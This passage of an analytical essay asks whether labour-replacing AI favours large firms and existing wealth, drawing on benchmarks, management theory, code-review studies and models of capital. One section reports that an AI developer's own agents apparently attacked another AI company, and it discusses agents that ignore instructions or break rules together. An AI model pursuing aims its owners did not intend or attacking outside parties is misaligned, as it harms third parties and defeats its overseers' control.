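The open models fell furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. These tests demand wide knowledge and long scientific work, where a bigger training budget probably helps most. That is a more likely reason for the gap than developers training their open models for published tests and then doing badly on secret ones, because neither of these tests was secret. Tests with private questions or answers account for 60 points of the total score, and four other tests make up 55 of those. HLE-Diamond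 is worth 10 points and Terminal-Bench-Science 15, so neither fits in the remaining five.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Second Thoughts argues that a lag of about eight months makes an AI product uncompetitive, and that Chinese developers partly depend on American models, for example to generate training data. If so, open-weight models limit what the leading developers can charge for last year's abilities, but are unlikely to overtake those developers' best models.

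### Famous founders without enough computing power

Several well-known researchers have left large developers to start their own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, set up Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised more than $1 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Such founders can attract colleagues and investors, but they have no older business to pay for years of losses. Safe Superintelligence's first billion might have paid for only one attempt at a frontier model at the training cost Axios forecast. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, but they left when a competitive model was far cheaper to train.

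Thinking Machines had released models by late 2026. Inkling Small, the better of its two models on the October leaderboard, scored 13 points, less than half the score of OpenAI's small and cheap GPT-6 Luna. Its successor did better with users, ranking 28th for building web pages in late November, one place above Grok 4.7, according to IT之家. A newcomer can evidently make a useful product for one purpose with a fraction of the leaders' money. Many of these founders avoid competing directly with the large developers by choosing areas they think those developers neglect.

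Investors have given another reason to doubt newcomers. Gavin Baker of Atreides Management argued at an event reported by The Information that companies such as Google and xAI already had good models, supercomputers, and users who supplied new data. Karin Fronczke of Fidelity thought OpenAI had a similar advantage, but Fidelity had invested in OpenAI and would benefit if others believed her. xAI is also odd evidence that newcomers are too late, since it was itself a newcomer in 2023.

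### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are developing the same faults

In 2024, after Sutskever left, Gwern predicted that OpenAI would decline in a way that outsiders would notice only years later. He thought it had beaten richer labs because its researchers had taste, meaning a sense of which unproven ideas to bet on. Most of those researchers had left. He expected that OpenAI could keep making its models larger and report ever better financial results, but would gradually lose its lead and then miss the next big idea. He thought OpenAI was either fine or already finished, with few possibilities in between.

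The prediction is hard to test, because rising revenue fits both outcomes. Its more specific parts have a mixed record. OpenAI lost its clear lead. Second Thoughts describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had moved ahead in the areas that mattered, while OpenAI had spread its efforts over video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping and a social network. Spreading effort this way is a familiar problem at large firms. But by spring OpenAI's models were again about as good as Anthropic's, and in November OpenAI was 3 points behind. Gwern had wondered whether OpenAI had enough ideas left for a GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, and the model ranked second.

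OpenAI also found at least one big idea after Gwern's essay. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, popularised models that reason at length before they answer. Gwern could reply that this work had begun under the old team, and his essay mentions rumours of it. Anthropic led in the next important product, coding agents.

His complaint about taste has held up better. He found ChatGPT's writing bland and thought people loved Claude in a way they never loved ChatGPT. Two years later, thezvi reported mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

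Individual departures are weak evidence about retention, because people have moved in both directions. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI, while Noam Shazeer joined it from Google. Employees' accounts are more informative about how the company works. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, wrote that OpenAI had grown from about 1,000 people to 3,000 during his year there, and that different teams kept writing their own software for the same purpose. Such duplication is an ordinary organisational inefficiency, yet his own team took Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks.

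OpenAI still releases models quickly. In September 2026 it replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within eleven weeks. This pace may have reduced quality somewhat. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than its predecessor as a coding agent, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse, mainly because it left important facts out of its answers.

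Anthropic's problems in 2026 came from growing faster than its supply of computing power. Second Thoughts reports frequent outages and at least three attempts to free up capacity that accidentally made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, less capable, in one case for more than a month. An established firm with spare data centres might have avoided these problems, so they are more typical of an upstart than of a large bureaucracy.

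Christensen's theory suggests that the new leaders could also become vulnerable by serving demanding customers and neglecting the cheap end of the market. Anthropic shows some signs of this. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 cost about $13 per task at its highest setting. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Meta's new small model matched Anthropic's cheapest current one, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost, so the established firm was undercutting the younger one. OpenAI was less exposed, since its GPT-6.1 Terra scored 38 for $0.17 per task, only 3 cents more than Meta's model. Both new leaders also cut the price per token of their best models by a fifth in November, so they still faced the competitive pressure that Leibenstein thought kept firms from becoming wasteful.

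## Whether AI will make large organisations more efficient

L Rudolf L agreed with the LessWrong commenter that large companies use talent badly today. But this problem comes from having to find, organise and motivate people, so L Rudolf L expected it to fade as AI took over their work.

Hiring would change first. An AI researcher is software, so a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* concedes that companies may still be bad at judging AI talent. But this would be less of a problem, because they could all copy whichever system had already performed well. An AI mathematician would also do the dull work that a human mathematician would refuse.

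Copying helps startups too. But if a startup and Google can run the same AI researcher, the company that can afford more copies gets more done. In the first section's formula, the large firm led by only 1.6 to 0.9 because it wasted most of its 4 units. If both firms reached an efficiency of 1, the large firm would lead by 4 to 1.

Richer companies might also run better AI, since a model can often improve its answer by using more computing power, and developers might stop selling their best models. For now, the extra computing power improves answers only a little. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's two most expensive settings scored 3 points apart on the Intelligence Index.

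L Rudolf L expected AI staff to reduce bureaucracy as well. An organisation of people has to split its knowledge into pieces small enough for one person, then spend much of its time passing the pieces around. AIs with more capacity and better organisational skills would need to do less of both.

Finally, a large company could copy any startup's product. A development team can cost $2 million a year, so Google would have to spend $20 billion a year to match 10,000 startups. If AI cut the cost of each copy to $10,000, Google could match them all for $100 million and offer the copies to its existing users. Startups would then lose the time they usually need to find customers before a larger company catches up.

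L Rudolf L added that Google might be too bureaucratic even for this, in which case some other company would do it. That outcome would fit the forecast that capital will win, but not the claim that today's established firms will. L Rudolf L also acknowledged a possible "crack" in the argument, because AI will not be perfectly capable in the short or medium term.

### Companies staffed by copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the idea further in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. He imagined Google running a million AI engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer. Dean and Shazeer both left Google in 2026, which lends some support to his point, because Google would still have had any AI copies of them.

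Management would change even more than engineering. Patel wrote that Sundar Pichai knows Google mainly through filtered reports, dashboards and important meetings. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and negotiate every contract. A central AI would then absorb what all the copies had learned. Patel thought it might make sense for Google to spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this central AI, because one strategic decision can make or lose the company billions.

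A whole company could multiply in the same way. Gwern argued that excellent companies cannot copy themselves until they have replaced all the others because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An automated company would not have this limit, so its owner could make a thousand copies of a team that had succeeded in one industry and assign them to other projects.

Patel also claimed that the *principal-agent problem*, in which employees pursue their own aims at their employer's expense, would disappear inside such a company. This would answer the commenter's complaint that a researcher can have a successful career while the company falls behind. But he expected the problem to get worse between the AIs in charge, which would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know almost nothing. He was 25 per cent sure that his account was roughly right.

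His prediction that firms will grow much larger relies on Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can be cheaper than buying it from others. Under that theory, AI will make firms larger only if it lowers the cost of organising work internally by more than the cost of buying it, and nobody knows whether it will. AI can also make buying cheaper by finding suppliers, negotiating with them and checking what they deliver. Suppose a job costs 5 to coordinate internally and 8 through a supplier, so the company keeps it. If AI reduces these costs to 2 and 1, the company will buy from the supplier instead.

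Patel himself thought markets would remain necessary, because a very large company can plan efficiently for something its customers don't want. Copying might lead a company to carry out such mistakes more thoroughly. Google, for example, put the defence of search ahead of coding agents. An automated Google would have had the same profits to protect and might well have made the same choice, which it would have carried out faster.

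### Losing control through layers of management

AI could also help large companies by getting instructions and information through the hierarchy intact. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) argues that losses as these pass from one layer to the next limit how large a company can become. It cites experiments by Frederic Bartlett in which people passed messages and drawings along a chain. After eighteen people had each redrawn the previous person's picture, an owl had become a recognisable cat.

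Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. In a company with *n* levels, an instruction from the top goes through *n* − 1 steps. If each step loses the same share, the fraction that survives is:

*A* = α^(*n* − 1)

A large company with seven levels, counting the top, has six steps, and a small one with three levels has two.

| Share carried out at each step | Large company, six steps | Small company, two steps | Large company's control relative to the small one's |
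|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

If AI raised the share from 90 to 99 per cent, the large company would achieve 77 per cent more of what its leaders intended, and the small one only 21 per cent more. The large company's disadvantage would almost disappear. This is probably the best argument that AI favours large companies, since the larger company gains more from the same tool.

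Williamson's full model also gives a company's most profitable size. For example, suppose each manager supervises ten people. A worker who does exactly what the leaders want produces goods worth 2, and each worker costs 1, including a share of the managers' pay. With *k* steps the company has 10^*k* workers and earns:

10^*k* × (2α^*k* − 1)

At 80 per cent control per step, the best size is 100 workers. At 90 per cent it is a million, and at 99 per cent it exceeds the world's population. The example assumes that the company can sell any amount at the same price, whereas in practice it would run out of customers much sooner. But the model suggests that AI could allow much larger companies as well as improve existing ones. In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), Canbäck noted that no American company had more than ten levels.

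A fixed loss at every step is a doubtful assumption, though. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, found that managers' control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while their control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. A sales target may therefore reach the bottom of a company well enough without AI. The larger gains from AI would have to come in work that is hard to measure, such as choosing a research direction, where it is also hardest to tell whether an AI has done what its managers wanted.

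Control may also get worse over time. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) simulates a manager with slightly wrong information who asks slightly wrong questions and gets even worse answers. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight out of ten runs. The paper concludes that technology can delay the collapse but never prevent it. No collapse occurred in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers fell only in proportion to the quality of the questions, so the conclusion depends heavily on one assumption about how people misunderstand each other. AIs that exchange information exactly might avoid the problem, although any people left at the top would still depend on summaries.

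Layers of management add delay as well as error. In the earlier example of waste and delay, with 15-fold yearly growth, halving the large firm's four-month delay would raise its useful compute from 0.65 to 1.02 times its rival's, even if it wasted as much as before. AI can already draft a proposal and summarise the objections in minutes, but the company saves little time if the committee that approves the proposal meets once a month.

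### The same tools in small companies

Small companies can buy most of the same AI as large ones, and they lack more of the skills it can provide. A large company already employs lawyers, translators and security specialists, while a startup of three people has to manage without them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that one person will be able to work at the scale of a traditional startup.

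Whether AI helps small or large companies more depends on whether the benefit grows with the size of the company. If AI gives every company the equivalent of ten extra specialists, a three-person startup more than quadruples its staff, while a company of 10,000 adds only 0.1%. If AI doubles what each employee can do, both double their output and their relative positions stay the same.

Software that is cheap to build also threatens the companies that sell it, including large ones. In McKinsey's annual survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). L Rudolf L imagined Google copying a startup's product and offering it to Google's users, but customers who can make their own version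 do not need Google's copy either.

Large companies have nevertheless been quicker to adopt AI agents. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share using agents widely in at least one department had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at about 22 per cent. Part of the gap may exist because a company with more departments is more likely to have at least one that uses agents widely. Few of the smaller companies surveyed are likely to resemble the startups that challenge Google.

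It is less clear that adoption has raised profits. Eighty per cent of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. That share would not reflect larger gains at companies that already had some. About 6 per cent reported large gains. Nearly three-quarters of that group said they had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. If reorganisation is what makes AI profitable, a company that finds it hard to reorganise will get less out of AI, however much it buys. But McKinsey sells advice on reorganisation, and successful companies may be more likely to call their changes fundamental.

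*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more reliable evidence, because it uses records of work instead of opinions. It covers 802 developers at one software company and their 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

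A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept rising with AI use. It doubled only after roughly nine months, and the company as a whole approached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect remains uncertain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

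The gain was mostly in code collections that the company had started since 2022, with almost none in older ones. This could matter a lot for established firms, which have decades of software to maintain. If AI doubled output on new code and added 10 per cent on old code, a startup with only new code would double its output, while a company that spends 80 per cent of its effort on old code would gain 28 per cent. Better AI may eventually handle old code as well as new code.

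### Who checks the work

AI can write faster than people can check its work. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. As the gap between these costs widens, companies can produce more and more work that they cannot afford to check.

If a change takes ten hours to write and two to check, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the whole job goes from 12 hours to 2.5, making it almost five times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the job would be at most six times as fast unless checking also took less time.

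A company can escape this limit by checking less. Catalini and colleagues predict that many will, because the company benefits from working faster while others bear part of the harm from its mistakes. They also warn against using one AI to check another, since both may miss the same errors. Automating junior jobs is also a problem, because people usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves. All of this comes from a theoretical model, and they do not measure how fast the gap is growing.

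The company that doubled its pull requests did hit this bottleneck. Each reviewer's load doubled, automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair changes more often. Either the old reviews had caught few serious faults, or the automated ones caught enough, or some faults had not yet been found.

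People at AI developers also seem to be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes. AI-written changes were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this difference disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

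Studies of open-source software disagree about how closely people examine AI's work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four out of five coding agents attracted more comments than human changes did, although projects accepted the agents' changes faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of the comments, so more comments need not mean more human attention.

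If checking or some later step limits output, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this pattern. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public code updates credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that this does not establish how much more usable software people produced. L Rudolf L's startup-copying company would face the same problem, because it would have to turn thousands of cheap copies into products that people wanted to use.

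A shortage of people who can check AI's work could favour either large companies or startups. Large companies have more experienced staff and can afford to pay for the damage when something goes wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete increasingly on their ability to vouch for what their AI has done. But a famous company has more to lose from a mistake, so it may check more carefully than a startup and release its products later.

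### Agents that pursue the wrong aim

Patel's claim that automated companies would have no principal-agent problem assumes that AI agents will pursue the company's goals. An AI has no career to advance, but it can still pursue a goal its owner did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked another AI company, Hugging Face (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

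Copying also raises the risk of a large failure. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking an important rule, about ten of them will break it, and their colleagues may notice. If 1,000 copies of one AI face the same situation, there might be a 1 per cent chance that they all break it together. The average number of violations is ten in both cases, but a company that could survive ten violations might not survive 1,000 at once.

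Williamson's α covers both misunderstanding and disagreement, and AI might remove the misunderstanding but not the disagreement. An AI agent that understands 99 per cent of its instructions but acts on only 90 per cent of them would serve the large company no better than its human managers do. The company would probably add human approvals to guard against this, which would bring back some of the bureaucracy that AI was meant to remove.

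### Whether developers keep the best AI for themselves

Small companies can buy the same tools as large ones only if the best tools are for sale. Google and Meta at first restricted some of their 2026 releases, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

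These restrictions were mostly short or applied to one dangerous use, so they gave developers little advantage in ordinary work. Google restricted Carbon for 13 days. If useful compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a head start of that length is equivalent to having about 10 per cent more useful compute. Developers also use their models internally before they announce them, and outsiders rarely know for how long. This period of internal use could matter much more than the delay between an announcement and a general release.

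Developers have a strong financial reason to sell their best models, especially if they are losing money, as Anthropic is. A developer that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to any competitor that sold one almost as good. Keeping the model private makes more sense for a developer with a clear lead, or for one whose model earns more inside the company than it would from customers. An established firm with profits from other businesses can also afford to do this for longer than a new leader can.

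Open-weight models limit how far behind everyone else could fall. Edwards and Emberson estimate that limit at about four months. A startup that makes accounting software could probably manage with a model four months old, but a competing AI developer might not, because it would be using the older model to build its next one.

### Whether AI research can make a lead last

Developers now claim that AI does a substantial part of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

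Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. They may also overstate the effect on speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35 per cent faster, though Claude presumably speeds up some of the rest too. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

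If better AI produces better research, which produces better AI, it may seem obvious that the leader will pull away. A simple model gives a more complicated answer. Let *A* be a developer's level of AI, and let its rate of improvement depend only on that level:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

If two developers follow the same equation and one starts three months behind, it reaches every level exactly three months after the leader. The lead in time never grows, however strong the feedback is. But three months become more valuable as progress speeds up:

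| Yearly growth in AI | Leader's level after a three-month lead (follower = 1) |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 15-fold | 2.0 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6 |

The feedback alone would not make the lead permanent. But a leader that was 5.6 times ahead could perhaps use those months to win the largest customers, buy scarce chips or persuade a government to restrict its competitors, and any of these could make the lead permanent.

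The gap in time grows only if the leader also improves faster at the same level of AI. For example, if the leader's AI grows 15-fold a year and the follower's tenfold, the ratio between them is 1.5 times its starting value after one year and 2.25 times after two. The leader could cause such a difference by withholding its latest model. A follower that can buy that model gets nearly the same help with its research, but one that has to use its own weaker model may improve more slowly.

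The need for experiments may keep the feedback weak, because AI researchers still have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes computing power. Suppose 60 per cent of a project's time goes on writing code and analysing results, and AI makes this ten times faster. If the other 40 per cent goes on waiting for experiments, the project is only about 2.2 times as fast. More AI staff would then add little, while developers with more chips could run more experiments at once. So Google might gain more than Anthropic from research automation, even if Anthropic had the better AI researcher.

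Ideas also spread between developers through publications, models trained on a competitor's answers, and people who change jobs. Shazeer, for example, could take his knowledge of Gemini to OpenAI. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer ideas would spread through job changes, because those systems could not choose to leave for a competitor. A developer could then keep its methods secret for longer, which would help whoever was ahead.

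So far, AI-assisted research has not produced a lasting lead. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1 to 26 per cent over six months. Competitors were also using AI in their research during those months, and Google briefly overtook Anthropic in October. Some of the research from that period may not have reached a released model yet, so a stronger effect could appear in 2027.

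## The case that AGI would make existing power permanent

If labour-replacing AI lets money buy results directly, it strengthens whoever already has money and weakens everyone who has only their work to offer. The second effect is central to L Rudolf L's argument about society, because powerful institutions have so far had to share their gains with the people whose work they needed.

### Why people would lose their leverage

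Strikes and mutinies work only if employers need their workers and rulers need their soldiers. L Rudolf L argues that the same need explains much of the social progress of the last few centuries. Competing states did better when their citizens were educated, free and fairly prosperous, because such citizens invented things, ran factories and paid taxes. Feudal lords did better by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants and spending it on war, but even they needed the peasants alive. Once AI runs the economy and the army, a state that spends heavily on its people could fall behind a rival that spends the same money on data centres.

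L Rudolf L also credits Enlightenment ideas and greater wealth with making states kinder. AI would add to the wealth, but its effect on the ideas is hard to predict. So governments might keep looking after people who were no longer useful to them, but those people would depend on goodwill and have little leverage. L Rudolf L thinks democracy is the best protection, but only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

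Ambitious people could also lose their routes to wealth and influence. AI tools make it easier to found a company today, but an investment fund might eventually fund hundreds of startups run by AIs, with no human founders to get rich. Human scientists may have little left to discover in fields where an AI can easily check its answers. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek were influential partly because genius is rare. If AIs wrote a great many ideologies, any single one could go unnoticed. L Rudolf L is less sure about coups. If machines did the fighting, fewer people would have to agree to a coup, but software could also enforce the chain of command more strictly than custom does.

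Politics would probably change least, since voters seem to want human leaders and politicians make the rules. This exception could undo much of the argument, because an outsider who won an election could tax the owners of AI, however hard it had become to get rich from nothing. The forecast is therefore incomplete without a reason to think politicians will not redistribute wealth on a large scale.

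### The rarity of deliberate levelling

L Rudolf L takes that reason from *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality by Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome. Scheidel found that four shocks had produced the large reductions in inequality: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Conscious political choices had almost never reduced it on a similar scale. Stanford FSI's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* reports that he thought it might be "nearly impossible" to reverse the present trend towards concentration. It adds that he knew the limits of his older sources, some of which are unreliable. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, called the book a key contribution but hoped other scholars would look for peaceful ways to reduce inequality.

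AGI might make even plagues and wars less effective at reducing inequality. After the Black Death, wages rose in much of western Europe because workers had become scarce. In the world wars, governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, which made it easier to justify heavy taxes on the rich. Neither mechanism works if machines can replace workers and soldiers.

But Scheidel's evidence concerns the gap between rich and poor, while calcification depends on whether the same people stay at the top. Christiano observes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. So although inequality has often lasted, there is far less historical evidence that the same people kept their wealth. Scheidel's findings make it plausible that people will be unequal when AGI arrives, but they don't show that the social order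 would then freeze.

### L Rudolf L's best and worst cases

L Rudolf L's best case, a society like a much richer Norway that hardly changes, might contain no poverty. He calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, to roughly 70,000 times its present level, before giving away 1 per cent of it would provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. If AI made the economy double every six months, this would take eight years.

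In a worse case, a few AI trillionaires have almost unchecked power, and each family's rank depends on how much capital it held when labour-replacing AI arrived. Most people might accept this order, as most people accepted feudalism. In the worst case, institutions gradually shift their spending from people to AI that increases their power, and humanity eventually goes extinct.

Many readers took the essay as advice to save money or join an AI company while they still could. L Rudolf L later wrote that this was the opposite of what he wanted. He was concerned about power, and whether people who start with nothing can still change the world around them. A basic income would not address that concern. Everyone could receive the same generous payment for life and still live under a permanent ruling class, if nobody could ever challenge the people who controlled the AI.

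### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, because they live on the rent from a resource such as oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, which Rudolf Laine (L Rudolf L) wrote with Luke Drago, predicts that AGI will put many more governments, and companies too, in this position. The "curse" is that powerful institutions lose their incentive to invest in people once their income comes from AI. Technology companies have offered their engineers free meals and laundry because competitors wanted to hire them, but a company staffed by AIs would have no reason to offer these benefits.

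Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies grew to provide a share of an ordinary country's revenue similar to oil's share in those two countries, its government would have less reason to care whether its citizens could earn a living.

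However, oil states treat their people very differently, so a resource that frees rulers from depending on their people evidently doesn't determine how they treat them. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural-resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

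The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that rulers of the generous autocracies share wealth because they fear revolt. Norway escaped the resource curse because it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine think AGI would close off Oman's route, since a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones could detect and defeat a revolt. If they are right, only Norway's route would remain, and a country's institutions when labour-replacing AI arrives would matter far more than they did for oil, because people would have little chance to correct them by force afterwards.

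They also expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries. AI would keep improving and could do those people's jobs.

### What happens to wealth without wages

The economic part of the argument needs only a small model. Suppose a family lives entirely on the returns from what it owns. It has wealth *W*, earns a return *r* each year and saves a share *s* of that return. Its wealth then grows according to:

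d*W*/d*t* = *srW*

Two families with the same *s* and *r* grow their fortunes at the same rate, so the ratio between them never changes. Small differences in saving or returns compound into enormous gaps, as this table shows for two groups that start equally rich.

| First group | Second group | Time for the ratio between them to double | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 20%, saves 60% | Earns 20%, saves 60% | Never | 1 |
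| Earns 20%, saves 90% | Earns 20%, saves 60% | 11.6 years | about 400 |
| Earns 20%, saves 60% | Earns 15%, saves 60% | 23 years | about 20 |

(If returns arrive once a year instead of continuously, the 11.6 years become 13.3.)

This result changes if both families also earn a wage *w* and save the same share of it. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *s*(*rW* + *w*), so each family's wealth grows as if it owned an extra *w*/*r* of capital. At a 5 per cent return, a wage of $50,000 is equivalent to $1 million of capital. A family that starts with nothing can then build up wealth, and one that starts with $10 million ends up only about 11 times as rich. Without the wage, the first family would never have any wealth. In this sense, labour-replacing AI would destroy most people's only valuable asset, their ability to earn a wage.

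In the model, though, today's richest families do not necessarily stay the richest. If a group with 1 per cent of all wealth saved 90 per cent of its returns and everyone else saved 60 per cent, the group would own more than everyone else combined after about 77 years. But only people who are already well off can save that much. At a 20 per cent return, someone with $100,000 earns $20,000 a year and would have to live on $2,000 of it, while someone with $10 million would have $200,000 to spend.

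Christiano describes the same process, in which the most patient investors gradually acquire nearly everything and the distribution then stops changing. He says this hasn't happened yet because people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. An owner also has to rely on managers who never quite share the owner's values, so control drifts a little with each generation. But people design machines and can understand them much better than they understand one another, so an owner might keep control of machines indefinitely. He found this plausible but far from certain.

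### Whether capital would take all the income

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will be right about the future. He was wrong about the past, they explain, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. When the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and workers earn more, so inequality from this source corrects itself.

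How strongly it does so depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when the relative price changes. In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to:

(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of all income and capital per worker doubles. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25 per cent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49 per cent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect σ to rise above 1 once robots can do what workers do, because adding robots would then no longer require adding workers.

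If nearly all income came from capital, it would be about as unequal as wealth is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. The wealth that would gain most from AI is even more concentrated, since the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which contributes nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach 0.95, when the record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. It would stay there if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same share and earned the same return. They think it more likely that the rich would save a larger share and earn a higher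 return, so the gap would keep growing.

New companies now counteract this a little, because founders and early employees make fortunes that would otherwise go to people who were already rich. When the founder is an AI, its owner receives the founder's share. Small investors also miss much of the growth of young companies, which increasingly stay private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Microsoft shareholders indirectly own a little of OpenAI, but such holdings make up for only part of what small investors miss.

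People could still rise through luck, but their chances would be poor. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it. Staking 20 per cent of one's wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2 per cent per bet. Someone far behind would have to stake much more to catch up, and a person who staked everything each time would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after ten bets. To stay at the top, rich families would mostly have to avoid mistakes. An heir who spent the fortune could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that prevent their descendants from spending too fast.

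Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income can rise much more easily than it can reach 100 per cent. He sees two ways labour's share could become negligible. Machines could replace people perfectly, leaving no task at which people have even a comparative advantage. Or people could keep earning something while capital grows without limit and dwarfs their wages.

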